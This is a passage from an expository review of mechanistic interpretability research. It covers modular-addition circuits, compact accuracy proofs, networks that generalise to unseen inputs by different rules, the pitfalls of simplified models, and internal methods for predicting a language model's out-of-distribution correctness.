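The table describes only one head, and a claim about the network's answers must also account for the other steps. Descriptions of weights are also usually approximate. For example, the scores might rise along every row of a simplified table that differs slightly from the real one. The simplified table can still be used to predict the answer for every input, but the predictions are guaranteed only if someone has shown that the differences never add up to enough to change an answer.

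### Addition on a circle

The best-known network that researchers have read in this way adds two numbers modulo 113. It gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called *grokking*.

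Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network works as follows:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* in the same way. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. This places the numbers on a circle, and the network uses several circles with different values of *k*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two numbers, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
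3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).
4. The network adds up these cosines over its values of *k*. The total is the *logit* of *c*, meaning its score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

When *c* is the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. One circle would be enough in principle, but some wrong answer would then score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The trained network uses five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the number one above it would score about −2.

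The weights at both ends of the network show this structure directly. The embedding has substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of *k*), and later parts of the network make significant use of five of those. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits is almost entirely a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

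For the middle of the network, the team relied on activations. The combinations of MLP units that the output weights use were close to multiples of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which explained between 93% and 98% of their variance. This establishes approximately what the MLP computes, but not how. Each MLP unit adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, and it isn't obvious how such units produce products of sines and cosines. The result still covers every input, because the team could compute the activations for all 12,769 pairs.

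The team used ablations to test whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss (a measure of error that also counts low confidence in the right answer), while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that the output weights read from the MLP raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

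Unlike a lookup table, the network gets thousands of pairs right that it never saw in training, and all of its answers depend on the same five frequencies. These frequencies are therefore a good candidate for Davies's causal common factor. Running the network on all 12,769 pairs gives its exact error rate, so interpretability isn't needed to establish its reliability.

The account was more informative about the network during training. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits at different stages and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the intact network's results hardly changed, remaining right on the training pairs and poor on the others. But removing the frequencies did more and more damage, so the network was gradually coming to rely on the general mechanism for pairs it had already memorised. Accuracy on the other pairs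 jumped later, once a penalty on large weights had removed most of the memorised answers. Behavioural tests would have detected almost none of the internal change during those 8,000 passes.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared two in detail. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention weights, so it added the vectors for the two numbers before the MLP. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The first seemed to use the algorithm that Nanda's team had found, which Zhong and colleagues named the *Clock* because it adds angles like the hours on a clock face. The second used an algorithm they named the *Pizza*.

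The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all pairs with that sum have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore find the answer from the line the midpoint is on, or from the pair of opposite "slices" it falls into.

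This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) have different sums, but all their midpoints are at the centre of the dial, where the lines cross. A circle of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but it has pairs that come close, and their midpoints are near the centre. The formulas for the logits show the same difference:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

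Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. It multiplies every answer's score equally, so on a given circle it reduces the top answer's margin but never changes which answer scores highest.

Zhong and colleagues used three tests to distinguish the algorithms. The first measured whether small changes to the vectors for *a* and *b* affect a logit in the same way. The effects should match under the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the vectors, but generally not under the Clock, which multiplies them. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other. A network that adds the two vectors at the start is very unlikely to score low, so this test is better at ruling out the Clock than at confirming the Pizza.

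The second test compared the logits of correct answers. In the constant-attention network, they depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as the extra factor predicts, and in the other network they did not.

The third test kept only one circle of the embedding. The constant-attention network then got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's single-circle logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Keeping three circles raised the network's accuracy to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The ordinary network got every pair right with three circles.

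The intact networks give the same answers on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs. As with the XOR algorithms, whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza therefore doesn't affect the claim about which rule it applies. It does affect predictions about what happens when someone prunes the network or adds noise to it, because the Pizza account implies which pairs should fail first.

It is less clear how widely either account applies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy met their strict standard for circular embeddings, and among transformers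 with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team did not explain most of those.

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than they seem. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that both are versions of one general method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets you find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first leaves the candidates 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second leaves 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this. McCracken and colleagues suggest that each group of units instead narrows the answer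 down to numbers that are close together on its own circle, a looser kind of candidate list that they call an *approximate coset*, and that combining several circles leaves one answer.

The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus could be split. They loosened this hypothesis after finding that units that fitted the exact version did not behave meaningfully differently from units that didn't. They then fitted simple waves to the units of many networks with one to four layers. Replacing the units with the fitted waves usually preserved accuracy, though the later layers of the deeper transformers also needed a more complicated kind of wave. The shared description covers more networks than the Clock or the Pizza does, but it predicts less about any one of them because it rules out less.

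Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to groups of MLP units with the same frequency. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, these inputs formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Adding angles, as the Clock is supposed to do, would have produced only the edge of the disc. They also proved that the Clock's shape cannot arise in these inputs if each unit adds one wave in *a* to one wave in *b* and the positions of the two waves follow the same distribution. The theorem covers only the inputs to the first MLP layer, so two networks that satisfy it could still process the disc differently afterwards.

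The episode is a reason for caution about claims regarding a network's internal process. Nanda's team had evidence from weights, activations and ablations, and all of it supports the existence of the five frequencies and the form of the logits. Later work disputes the middle step, where the team had fitted a formula to activations without working out how the weights produce it.

### Two readings of group multiplication

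Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. The ways of reordering a list form another group, where combining two means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the earlier analysis to such groups. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network represents each element as a matrix and combines two elements by multiplying their matrices. Rotations of a circle can be written as matrices, so the proposal also covered modular addition.

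In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits based on *cosets*, which are sets of elements that share a property, such as all the reorderings that move the first item to third place. A network could identify a reordering without matrix multiplication by determining where the first item ends up, then the second, and so on, until only one reordering is left.

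The two accounts predict the same answers, since both describe correct ways to combine reorderings. McCracken and colleagues think Stander's result refutes the claim that networks always use the matrix method. The result also fits their own theory, because approximate cosets generalise cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the dispute as less settled. According to their summary of a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues, the two teams' explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other, and the field had no systematic criteria for choosing between them.

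Wu and colleagues tested explanations formally by translating them into proofs about the network's accuracy. This test is stricter than checking whether an explanation matches patterns in the activations. Two incompatible explanations can each match some of those patterns, but an explanation that omits or misdescribes an important step will usually give a weak guarantee of accuracy. The test would not necessarily single out one explanation, because two could both support good proofs if each described real structure in the weights.

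### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K numbers and outputs the largest. Their main networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had one attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, and average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

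The weights suggest a simple explanation: the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, its attention weight is multiplied by about 3.4 on average. If the sequence contains 41 and three copies of 40, the head gives 41 about 53% of its attention, so the right answer should come out slightly ahead. Sequences like this leave the smallest margin, so they are a sensible place to look for errors. When copying numbers up to about 6, the head also does not reliably favour the copied number over all others, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers.

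A proof in this method consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. An incorrect explanation of how the network works can make this bound low but not false, because the argument holds for all weights.

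The explanation reduces how much the program has to compute. Without it, the program has to run the network on all 17 million sequences. If the researcher knows that the head's output is separate from the other paths through the network, and that the order of the numbers barely matters, she can use only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. She then extends the results to the remaining sequences, with a worst-case allowance for the order. Shorter proofs also use the pattern in the attention scores and replace large tables with a few numbers.

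The calculation still has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained part with an average or typical value, but a proof has to assume the most damaging value that part could take, which Gross and colleagues call a *pessimal ablation*.

They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 networks. These are some of the results, averaged over the networks:

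| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Simplify the direct path, with a cruder error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

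The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees fall quickly for proofs shorter than that. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network, which they measured by how many dimensions of its behaviour the proof left unexplained. They also found some evidence that, for proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee.

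The last row of the table shows their main obstacle. The direct path, which carries the final number straight to the output, contributes almost nothing to the networks' answers, but bounding its effect crudely still destroyed the guarantee. The same can happen with any leftover that has no recognisable structure. Suppose a score includes 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1. A proof that uses only the size of the errors has to allow for all the signs agreeing, which would make the total 100. When one component's output feeds into another, the second component multiplies the allowance for the first, so the bound becomes useless long before the actual errors do any harm.

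These four-number networks have a single layer. A larger model has many more places for such errors to combine, and a larger share of it is likely to be unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge for the approach.

Testing one of these networks on a few thousand random sequences would estimate its accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point, with high confidence and without any explanation of how it works. The 95.3% guarantee is certain but looser. It is also an average over all sequences, so the network could be wrong on up to about 790,000 of them, although the proof doesn't show that it is wrong on any. A proof of 100% accuracy would establish the worst case, but among these strategies only running every sequence gives a figure close to the networks' true accuracy.

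Compact proofs are therefore more useful at present for comparing explanations than for certifying networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who assessed four interpretability methods, similarly see promise in the proofs because they account for several qualities of a good explanation at once. A network can pass an average ablation even if the explanation misses something that matters only on rare inputs. A proof has to allow for that omission, which weakens its guarantee.

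### A general rule that depends on word order

All the tasks so far have a fixed rule, which training builds into the weights. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a small transformer that has to work out a new rule from each prompt. The prompt gives colours for some symbols, such as A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and then shows what a function does with two of them, as in "B S D = pink blue pink". Here the function S puts the second symbol's colour on both sides of the first symbol's colour, so the correct answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue".

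The team trained the network on 10,000 such prompts and tested it on 2,000 others with new combinations of colours and functions. It got 94% right. To find out how, they traced the attention heads backwards from the output, disabling the other heads to see which ones mattered. Their account has three steps:

1. In the example, the network works out which position each colour came from. Pink belongs to D, which is in third place, and blue belongs to B, in first place. The pattern is therefore third, first, third.
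2. In the question, it links each colour to the position of its symbol. Red is now first and blue is third.
3. It goes through the pattern and outputs the colour linked to each position, which gives blue, red, blue.

This procedure works for any colours and for any function that rearranges or repeats its arguments. The team found no sign that the network stores a separate representation of each function. Simple classifiers trained on its internal vectors could not identify which function a prompt used.

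Tang and colleagues tested the account by swapping the position information of the two symbols in the question. As predicted, the main output head switched its attention from the correct colour to the other one, and random shuffles of the positions did not have this systematic effect. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, so the network still answered most prompts correctly, which they attribute to other heads that do similar work. Removing any single head made little difference, so the circuit they describe is one of several ways the network reaches the answer.

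The network handles a narrower range of prompts than the three steps suggest. In every training prompt, the function symbol came second, as in "A S B". When Tang and colleagues moved it to the front, as in "S A B", accuracy fell to chance. The rule generalises to new colours and new functions but not to a new word order. They report this as an observed limitation and do not derive it from the circuit. A closer look at the circuit might have led them to suspect it, because they think the network locates each symbol by its position relative to the function symbol. But their evidence came from activations on prompts in the usual order, so it couldn't establish what the same heads would do with a different one.

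They repeated the analysis on a second network with three layers in each half instead of two, fewer heads per layer, and functions of up to five arguments. It got 96% of its test prompts right, and they found heads with the same roles, except that one head did what two had done in the first network. The replication makes it less likely that the mechanism is an accident of one training run, though both networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

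## Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input from internal evidence

Tang and colleagues tried a new word order and found that their network fails on it. An account of the network's internals would have been more useful if it had predicted this failure using only prompts in the usual order. To test whether researchers can make such predictions from internal evidence, they need networks that behave the same way on familiar inputs but differently on new ones. If every network behaved the same way on the new inputs, a researcher could predict the behaviour of the next one without looking inside it.

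### Training data that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as True or False. Two rules fit the training data. Under the *counting rule*, a string is True if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The *nesting rule* also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from the left. The string "(())" is True under both rules, and "(()))" is False under both. But "())(()" is True under the counting rule and False under the nesting rule, because its first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

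Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither, so the two rules fit the data equally well. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. For each of the 18 combinations, the team trained 15 networks with different random starting weights and data orders. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The team then tested them on 1,000 new strings that satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

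The networks formed three groups, with considerable scatter. In the counting group, 66 networks labelled every new string True, and 61 of these had only one layer. The nesting group was looser, with only 28 networks, all with two or three layers, labelling at least 90% of the new strings False, and only three labelling all of them False. Many of the deeper networks fell in between, so "applies the nesting rule" is often only an approximate description, even when it is the best available.

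The third group contained 18 networks that classified a new string by its first bracket, answering True if it was an opening bracket and False if it was a closing one. This heuristic would score only about 75% on familiar strings, since it gets all the True strings right but half the False ones wrong. The 18 networks scored at least 99% on those strings, so they must process them differently. The first-bracket heuristic determines their answers only on a kind of string absent from their training data, so nobody could have found it by testing additional familiar strings.

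Li and colleagues think the heuristic is left over from early training. They suggest that a network first learns to use the first bracket, then learns something better and suppresses the old circuit only on familiar strings. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay, which fits earlier work suggesting that weight decay removes circuits a network no longer needs. Other one-layer networks also seemed to pass through a first-bracket stage before settling on the counting rule. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the networks' answers at a few saved points in training. The team did not locate the suppressed circuit.

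The results also count against the guess that training produces the simplest rule. Weight decay should favour simpler solutions, but it made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule more common in those with two. Some networks that differed only in their random starting weights or data order had results more than 90 percentage points apart on the new strings.

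### Attention patterns that predict the rule

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined where its heads attend after it has read the whole string, just before it answers. In "())(()", the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, counted from the left, runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The third position is a *violation* because closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. A head *tracks violations* on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions. They called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions.

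Hierarchical heads could be found using only familiar strings, since strings that fail both rules often contain violations. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled more than half of the new strings False. However, only 68% of the deeper networks that labelled more than half of the new strings False had a hierarchical head, so checking for one would miss the rest.

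These percentages depend on how common the nesting rule was in the collection. The *AUROC* is a better measure for comparing predictors. Here it is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen network from the nesting group a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On networks held out from the analysis, the presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUROC of 0.85. Five simple statistics about attention, which did not use the idea of nesting, gave 0.88. A predictor that used only a network's depth, width and weight decay did best, at 0.95.

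When the team held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the predictor based on training settings fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the head scored 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75. Internal evidence therefore helped most with networks trained in an unfamiliar way, although its accuracy also fell on them.

A second experiment used 79 larger networks, with about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. "The dog does chase the cats that do sleep" becomes "Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep?" A network could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two are the same word in every training sentence, but not in "The dog that doesn't sleep does chase the cats". Li and colleagues looked for early attention heads that attend to the main auxiliary on familiar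 sentences, and found at least one in 59 networks. The precision and recall they report imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 networks without such a head.

The heads therefore carry some information about the rule, but the familiar sentences are not enough to justify their name. The first auxiliary is also the main one in all of those sentences, so a head that always attends to the first auxiliary would pass the test. The evidence for a link between the heads and the main-clause rule comes from comparing many networks whose behaviour on new sentences the team already knew.

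Theory also gives a reason not to infer too much from a single attention pattern. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied two-layer transformers that generate balanced strings with several types of bracket. People usually process such strings with a *stack*, a list that gains an entry when a bracket opens and loses one when it closes. We would expect a network that used a stack to attend mostly to the most recent unclosed bracket. Wen and colleagues proved that, if the first layer is minimal, the second layer can predict perfectly whenever its attention satisfies a broader "balance" condition, which both stack-like patterns and other patterns can satisfy. The trained networks usually lacked the stack-like pattern.

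A method is called *myopic* if it examines components one at a time. The theorem shows that such a method can miss a rule the whole network implements, which may explain why a third of the nesting networks in the later study had no hierarchical head. Attention patterns may still be useful evidence, because training may produce some of the possible solutions much more often than others. A pattern can then be a good statistical sign of a rule even if the rule doesn't require it.

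### Predicting a rule without explaining it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads help to produce the nesting rule. They made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which removes any tracking of violations and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The result depended on the type of head. In networks where what the team calls *violation-detecting* heads, which consistently attend to violations, were active on the new strings, this ablation reduced agreement with the nesting rule, as expected if the heads help to implement it.

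Other heads, called *sign-matching* heads, attend to violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. The new strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so they never end in a violation, and these heads attend to the positions without one. Networks with sign-matching heads were also more likely to follow the nesting rule, but ablating those heads made the networks follow it more closely. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with an average pattern, gave similar results.

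This finding depends on sorting heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations on the new ones. When the team instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a researcher would have when making a prediction, ablating either type tended to reduce agreement with the nesting rule. In the question task, ablation changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues present their result as proof that a split between prediction and causation can happen, not as a general result.

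The ablations also show that tests on familiar inputs can greatly underestimate a component's importance on new ones. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on the new strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The team suggests that backup circuits compensate for the lost attention on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones. If so, a component that seems unnecessary when ablated on familiar inputs may still determine which rule a network follows on new ones.

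Li and colleagues use these results to argue that interpretability research should try to predict behaviour on unseen inputs as well as the effects of interventions. They point out that geneticists learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Direct interventions can mislead, since editing a single gene can set off unrelated processes in the cell. They take an *instrumentalist* view, in which a description of a network is good if it yields correct predictions, whether or not what it describes causes the behaviour. Users also care more about how a network will behave on new inputs than about what happens when someone ablates a head.

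I would accept most of this argument for a large collection of similar networks, but it supports claims about a single network less strongly.

The correlation comes from hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new strings was already known, and nobody has hundreds of differently trained copies of a large language model. If a pattern doesn't cause the behaviour, a change in training can break the link between them without warning. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings shows the link weakening. The method can also choose only among rules that somebody has thought of. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads whether they followed the counting rule or the first-bracket heuristic, so the absence of these heads could not have revealed the heuristic.

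Researchers can also use a causal explanation to predict behaviour. Li and colleagues cite *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), in which Gurnee and colleagues studied a counting task. They inspected attention patterns, proposed a specific way the model could fail, and confirmed it by constructing a kind of visual illusion for the model. This kind of prediction doesn't require a collection of networks, and it tests the explanation on an input chosen because the explanation implies a surprising result.

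### Explanations that fit only the familiar inputs

Even a causal account of a network can be too simple to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Researchers often reduce a network's vectors to a few dimensions before interpreting them, and treat the simplified version as a substitute for the network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still matches the original when the inputs change.

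The networks had two layers with one attention head each and learned to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. Their accuracy was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets, and about 75% on strings with deeper nesting. They seemed to use a sensible algorithm in which the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

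The second layer's head selects earlier tokens by comparing a *query* vector for the current token with a *key* vector for each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which they varied most. With four dimensions left, the simplified network gave the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar strings. On new arrangements, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified network would have underestimated the range of inputs the original could handle.

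Another simplification had the opposite effect. The head gives most of its attention to one bracket, so the team made it attend only to the highest-scoring one. This version matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. The original sometimes picked out the right bracket and still got the answer wrong because it also attended to others. A researcher who described the head as attending to the most recent unclosed bracket would therefore have overestimated the network's accuracy on deeper strings.

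The first failure probably arose because the strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even. That can be enough for familiar strings, but harder ones need finer distinctions that account for little of the variation between vectors. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same problem in a network trained to compute an easy feature and a hard one. With only two dimensions of the network's internal vectors kept, the easy feature could still be read perfectly, but the hard feature could not be read better than chance until at least four were kept. A simplification can preserve most of the variation in a network's vectors and still remove information that a rule depends on.

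Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that need a precise operation, such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that appeared to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because nearby text in real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. Collecting the vectors from a wider range of inputs might reduce these gaps, but a researcher would have to know which inputs to include. The networks were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time.

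### Checking the mechanism on the new input

A researcher who has the new input can check whether the network processes it in the usual way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this approach to predict whether a language model's answers are correct. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks:

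- decide whether a price lies between two bounds
- find the name that a short story does not repeat
- name the country a city is in
- answer multiple-choice questions from many subjects
- follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

For each task, the team took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to find where the model represents its variables. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, then works as follows for the names task:

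1. The researcher collects familiar stories that the model completes correctly.
2. She runs the model on a new story and saves the internal value that should record whether the repeated name came first or second.
3. She inserts this value into runs on many of the familiar stories.
4. For each run, she checks whether the model outputs the name that the algorithm predicts after the swap.
5. If it usually does, she predicts that the model's answer to the new story is correct.

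The idea is that a value the model computed properly should work in any story, while a garbled one will often fail. A second method, *value probing*, uses no swaps and instead trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the same location. It treats a confident reading as a sign that the answer is correct. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its output, and with ordinary *probes*, which are classifiers trained on internal vectors to separate correct answers from wrong ones. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a method scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. On familiar inputs, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored higher than counterfactual simulation, with 0.955 against 0.907 on prices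 and 0.940 against 0.919 on Harry Potter.

The ranking changed on new kinds of input. To create these inputs, the team altered details that should not affect the answer, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. The table shows one change for each task, with results for the best version of the confidence score and of counterfactual simulation.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
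|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice: a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The advantage was large where they knew the algorithm well, as with names, and small where they knew only part of it, as with multiple-choice questions, where the known algorithm covers how the model selects an option but not how it handles the law or algebra involved. Value probing was less reliable and scored only 0.61 on Chinese names.

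Part of the improvement comes from the features and part from the method. The fairest way to compare features is to use the same kind of probe in different locations. Averaged over the ten changed settings, probes scored 0.78 on the algorithm's variables, 0.71 on the last token and 0.68 on parts of the model that the algorithm treats as irrelevant. Knowing which values the model uses therefore helped, and simulation added more by testing what those values do.

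Variables with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) usually better predicted whether the model's answer was correct, but this relationship did not hold as IIA approached 100%. Some values in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly even when its final answer is wrong.

These results are evidence about which inputs the algorithm covers, but they don't determine which rule the model applies. If a value from a story with Chinese names works in stories with English names, the model probably represents the variable the same way in both. This supports extending the algorithm to the story with Chinese names. But the method only predicts whether an answer is correct, so it can't distinguish between rules that both give the correct answer, as copying and modus ponens do when the premises match. All ten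 changes also left the task the same, so none of them tested a case where two candidate rules predict different answers, as the bracket experiment did.

A predicted mistake is also ambiguous, because the model may be applying a different rule, computing the right variable in another place, or failing at a later step. This prediction requires running the model on the new input, unlike the one from hierarchical heads, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't identify in advance which kinds of input will cause mistakes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as still a significant challenge for interpretability. It suggests looking for changes to the input that leave a model's internal processing unaffected, which would help only with the changes a researcher thinks to try.

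Internal checks can also be less informative than a well-chosen behavioural test. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter language model to turn English requests into database queries. The correct query uses the column and table names in the database's *schema*, a description of its structure, while the request uses synonyms. For example, a request for a "url" might require the column name "website". Only one copy saw the schema during training, so the other had to learn which names usually go with which words.

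The network trained with schemas got 99.1% of names right on test requests, and the one trained without them got 93.5%. Habibi and colleagues argue that accuracy hides the difference between the two networks, and propose three internal checks. First, changing a word in the schema must change which answer the network scores higher. Second, restoring that word's original vector in a single layer must undo at least 90% of the change. Third, the same layer must work across examples. The network trained with schemas passed all three checks on 76 of 100 pairs of prompts, and the one trained without them passed on 59.

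A network that never saw a schema in training should pass a good test of schema use much less often than that, so the checks are probably too easy. The first counts any large change in preference, even one in the wrong direction. The second and third add little because the two prompts differ only in the changed word, so restoring that word's vector in an early layer recreates most of the original run, whatever the network does with the word. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the passes in the network trained with schemas.

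Ordinary accuracy distinguished the networks better when it was measured on the whole query. The network trained with schemas produced exactly the right query 94.0% of the time, and the other network, working without a schema, did so 72.1% of the time. This was a larger gap than in the internal checks. Changing the prompts distinguished the networks further. The network trained with schemas clearly depends on them, since it got no queries exactly right when the team removed the schema. When the team added a schema to the other network's prompts, its score fell to 10.4%.

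## Circuits for logical inference in language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task from data built for it. A pretrained language model learns from text of every kind, and nobody trains it specifically to apply modus ponens. To find a logical rule in such a model, researchers have to write prompts that it mostly answers correctly, then search for the components that produce those answers. The choice of prompts limits the result as much as the choice of intervention does, because the circuit accounts only for how the model handles similar prompts.

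### Finding the rule before the fact

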